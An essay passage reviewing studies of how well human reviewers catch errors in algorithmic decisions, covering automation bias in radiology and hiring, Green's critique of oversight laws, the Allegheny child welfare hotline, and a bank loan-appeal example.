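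In one experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy and 702 civilians identified military targets, received advice and could then change their answers. The results suggest that the cadets' reliance on an algorithm's advice was better calibrated than the civilians'. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists often deferred to wrong advice from a simulated AI. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with the AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors.

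| Reviewers | Judged correctly when the AI was right | Judged correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Experts on teaching videos | 90% | 44% |

The least experienced radiologists judged 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 80 per cent incorrectly when it was wrong, as one would expect if they followed right and wrong suggestions equally often. The most experienced did better but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The teaching experts could partly tell right ratings from wrong ones (d′ was about 1.1), but they missed most of the planted errors.

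*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced ones stopped paying attention.

Some studies may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias appeared mostly in studies of crowd workers who had no stake in the task, or of experts doing unfamiliar work. It was weak or absent among experts doing their usual work. The radiologists are a counterexample, although they had come to trust the AI after it gave ten correct answers in a row.

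Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not screen out discrimination. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab reported in an early summary (2024) that they largely ignored both AIs, and in a later one (2025) that the fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. Reviewers, like applicants, can seldom detect discrimination from a single case.

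### The argument against oversight policies

Many laws nevertheless rely on human reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

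Green argues that none of these rules reliably protects people. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve each one. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. For example, American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The rules on "meaningful" oversight do not define that term, and the explanations they propose to help reviewers have not made them better at finding errors.

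Green argues that oversight policies also do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame from the people who chose a system to the employee who was supposed to check it. In 2020, news emerged that Detroit police had arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green concludes that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, or stop using it.

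The claim that human reviewers do not improve decisions is less certain than the point about blame, which holds even if reviewers catch some mistakes. Much of the evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which are harder to check than a fact in a credit file. Green also leaves open how far better design could improve human oversight.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But knowing about the bias may not be enough to prevent it, as Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

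### Call screeners with access to the records

Green acknowledges one field study in which staff corrected many of an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families. Some scores were wrong because a software fault gave the model incorrect data, often zeros in place of real values. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the original and the recalculated scores.

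The system flagged the families at highest risk, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases and 57 per cent of those the system flagged by mistake, so they overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken flags but also many correct ones.

The screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30 per cent of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate families who should have received the highest-risk flag whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

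A wrongly calculated score does not necessarily mean a wrong judgement about a child, since the model could also have been wrong with the right data. But the visits that followed suggest that the screeners judged well. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15 per cent of the others.

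De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute these results partly to what the screeners knew. The screeners had information from the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct data. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The study cannot separate these causes, and staff who have never worked without a score might do worse. The bank's reviewer is in a weaker position than the screeners because the original record she sees contains the same false default that caused the model's error.

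### Review with and without the AI's output

If seeing an AI's answer makes reviewers defer to it, one remedy is to hide the answer. Worledge and colleagues compared reviewers who saw an AI's answers with reviewers who didn't. Sixty-six law students checked whether companies that had bought old debts met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling a court makes for a company because the person it sued never replied. All the students had training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Half also saw recommendations, with links to the supporting passages, from a tool based on GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025.

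The table shows how the two groups handled three kinds of defect. The values of d′ are calculated from the published rates.

| Effect the defect should have had | Defects caught, without AI | Defects caught, with AI | Sound claims accepted, without AI | Sound claims accepted, with AI | d′ without AI | d′ with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the judgment (11 cases) | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
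| Reduce the amount (18 cases) | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Require an amended claim (44 cases) | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Students with the AI seem to have judged better, not just accepted more. They caught more defects of every kind, and in two of the three categories they also accepted more sound claims. But the numbers are small, and the improvement on the most serious defects is a single case. Average accuracy across all requirements rose from about 88 to 94 per cent, slightly above the AI's own 93 per cent. Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation where students without the AI had found the right answer.

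The tool's links to the case file probably helped by making its recommendations easy to check. The tool was also checking a company's claim, whereas in a loan appeal the decision under review is the model's own refusal.

Hiding the model's answer may therefore be more useful in an appeal. In the example with 10,000 refusals, the bank's model was wrong in one in 20 of all refusals but in about one in five of those appealed, so deferring to it does more damage in appeals. A reviewer who has not seen the score has to reach her own conclusion, though in the loan case she would still base it on a false record.

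Time and a checklist may matter more than the AI for catching defects. In a random sample of 92 real requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92. Students without the AI caught eight of 11 such defects, and the AI helped them catch one more. The students differed from court staff in several ways, but the gap between their results and the court's was much larger than the gain from the AI.

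Companies often cannot measure how well reviewers catch an AI's mistakes because they lack the correct answers to compare against. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated video advertisements accepted 75 per cent of an AI's warnings that a product looked wrong. On a separate set of advertisements with independent labels, only 46 per cent of the AI's warnings were correct. The reviewed advertisements may have contained more faults than the labelled set, so the researchers could not tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

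### What the applicant can add

People who appeal can give the reviewer evidence that was in neither the model's input nor the case file, such as a letter from a lender about a default. The reviewer could then correct a mistake even if she trusted the model completely, because the letter wasn't part of the model's input.

Researchers do not yet seem to have tested how much a person's own argument helps. The Los Angeles study could not test this because default judgments are made when the person sued does not reply, and only 6 per cent of people sued for debt in that court reply. To test it, researchers could give reviewers the same set of correct and incorrect refusals, half of them with the applicant's statement, and count how many of each kind they reversed. A persuasive statement without evidence might lead reviewers to reverse more of both kinds, while a document they can verify should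 mainly lead them to reverse more incorrect refusals.

Without new evidence, a new reviewer helps only if the first decision-maker's habits or interests caused the error.

### What people believe about reviewers

People affected by decisions respond strongly when a human is involved. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to read about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI decided whether to send the owner a warning, and in the other, a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and made the decision. The researchers also varied whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data came from a public register or from cameras.

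Participants rated the civil servant working with the AI higher on ability, benevolence and integrity than the AI alone, though the integrity result came from an exploratory analysis. Benevolence ratings were still negative on a scale from −3 to +3, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 for the AI alone. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect of its own on perceived integrity. People who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also considered the process fairer.

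Participants read that the civil servant would use their own judgement, but not how often that judgement was right, how long a case took or what was in the file. A city could therefore get the same ratings whether its civil servant catches most mistakes or almost none.

People care how much a human contributes to a decision, if they know. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants rated decisions as fairest when an official used a computer's prediction only as additional information, and as least fair when the computer decided alone. Decisions by an official without a computer, or by one who usually followed the computer, ranked in between. People seem to have preferred close human involvement partly because they thought it made decisions more accurate.

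That belief is reasonable when the official has time and independent information, as the call screeners did. But those participants knew how much the official relied on the computer, and a refused loan applicant usually does not. Her letter may say that "a member of staff" has reviewed the decision, whether that person called the lender about the default or spent four minutes rereading the same file.

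A bank could test its reviewers by adding to their queue some refusals it knows to be right or wrong, much as the researchers did with the teaching videos. If it published how often the reviewers handled each kind correctly, applicants would learn more than they do from the reviewer's name.
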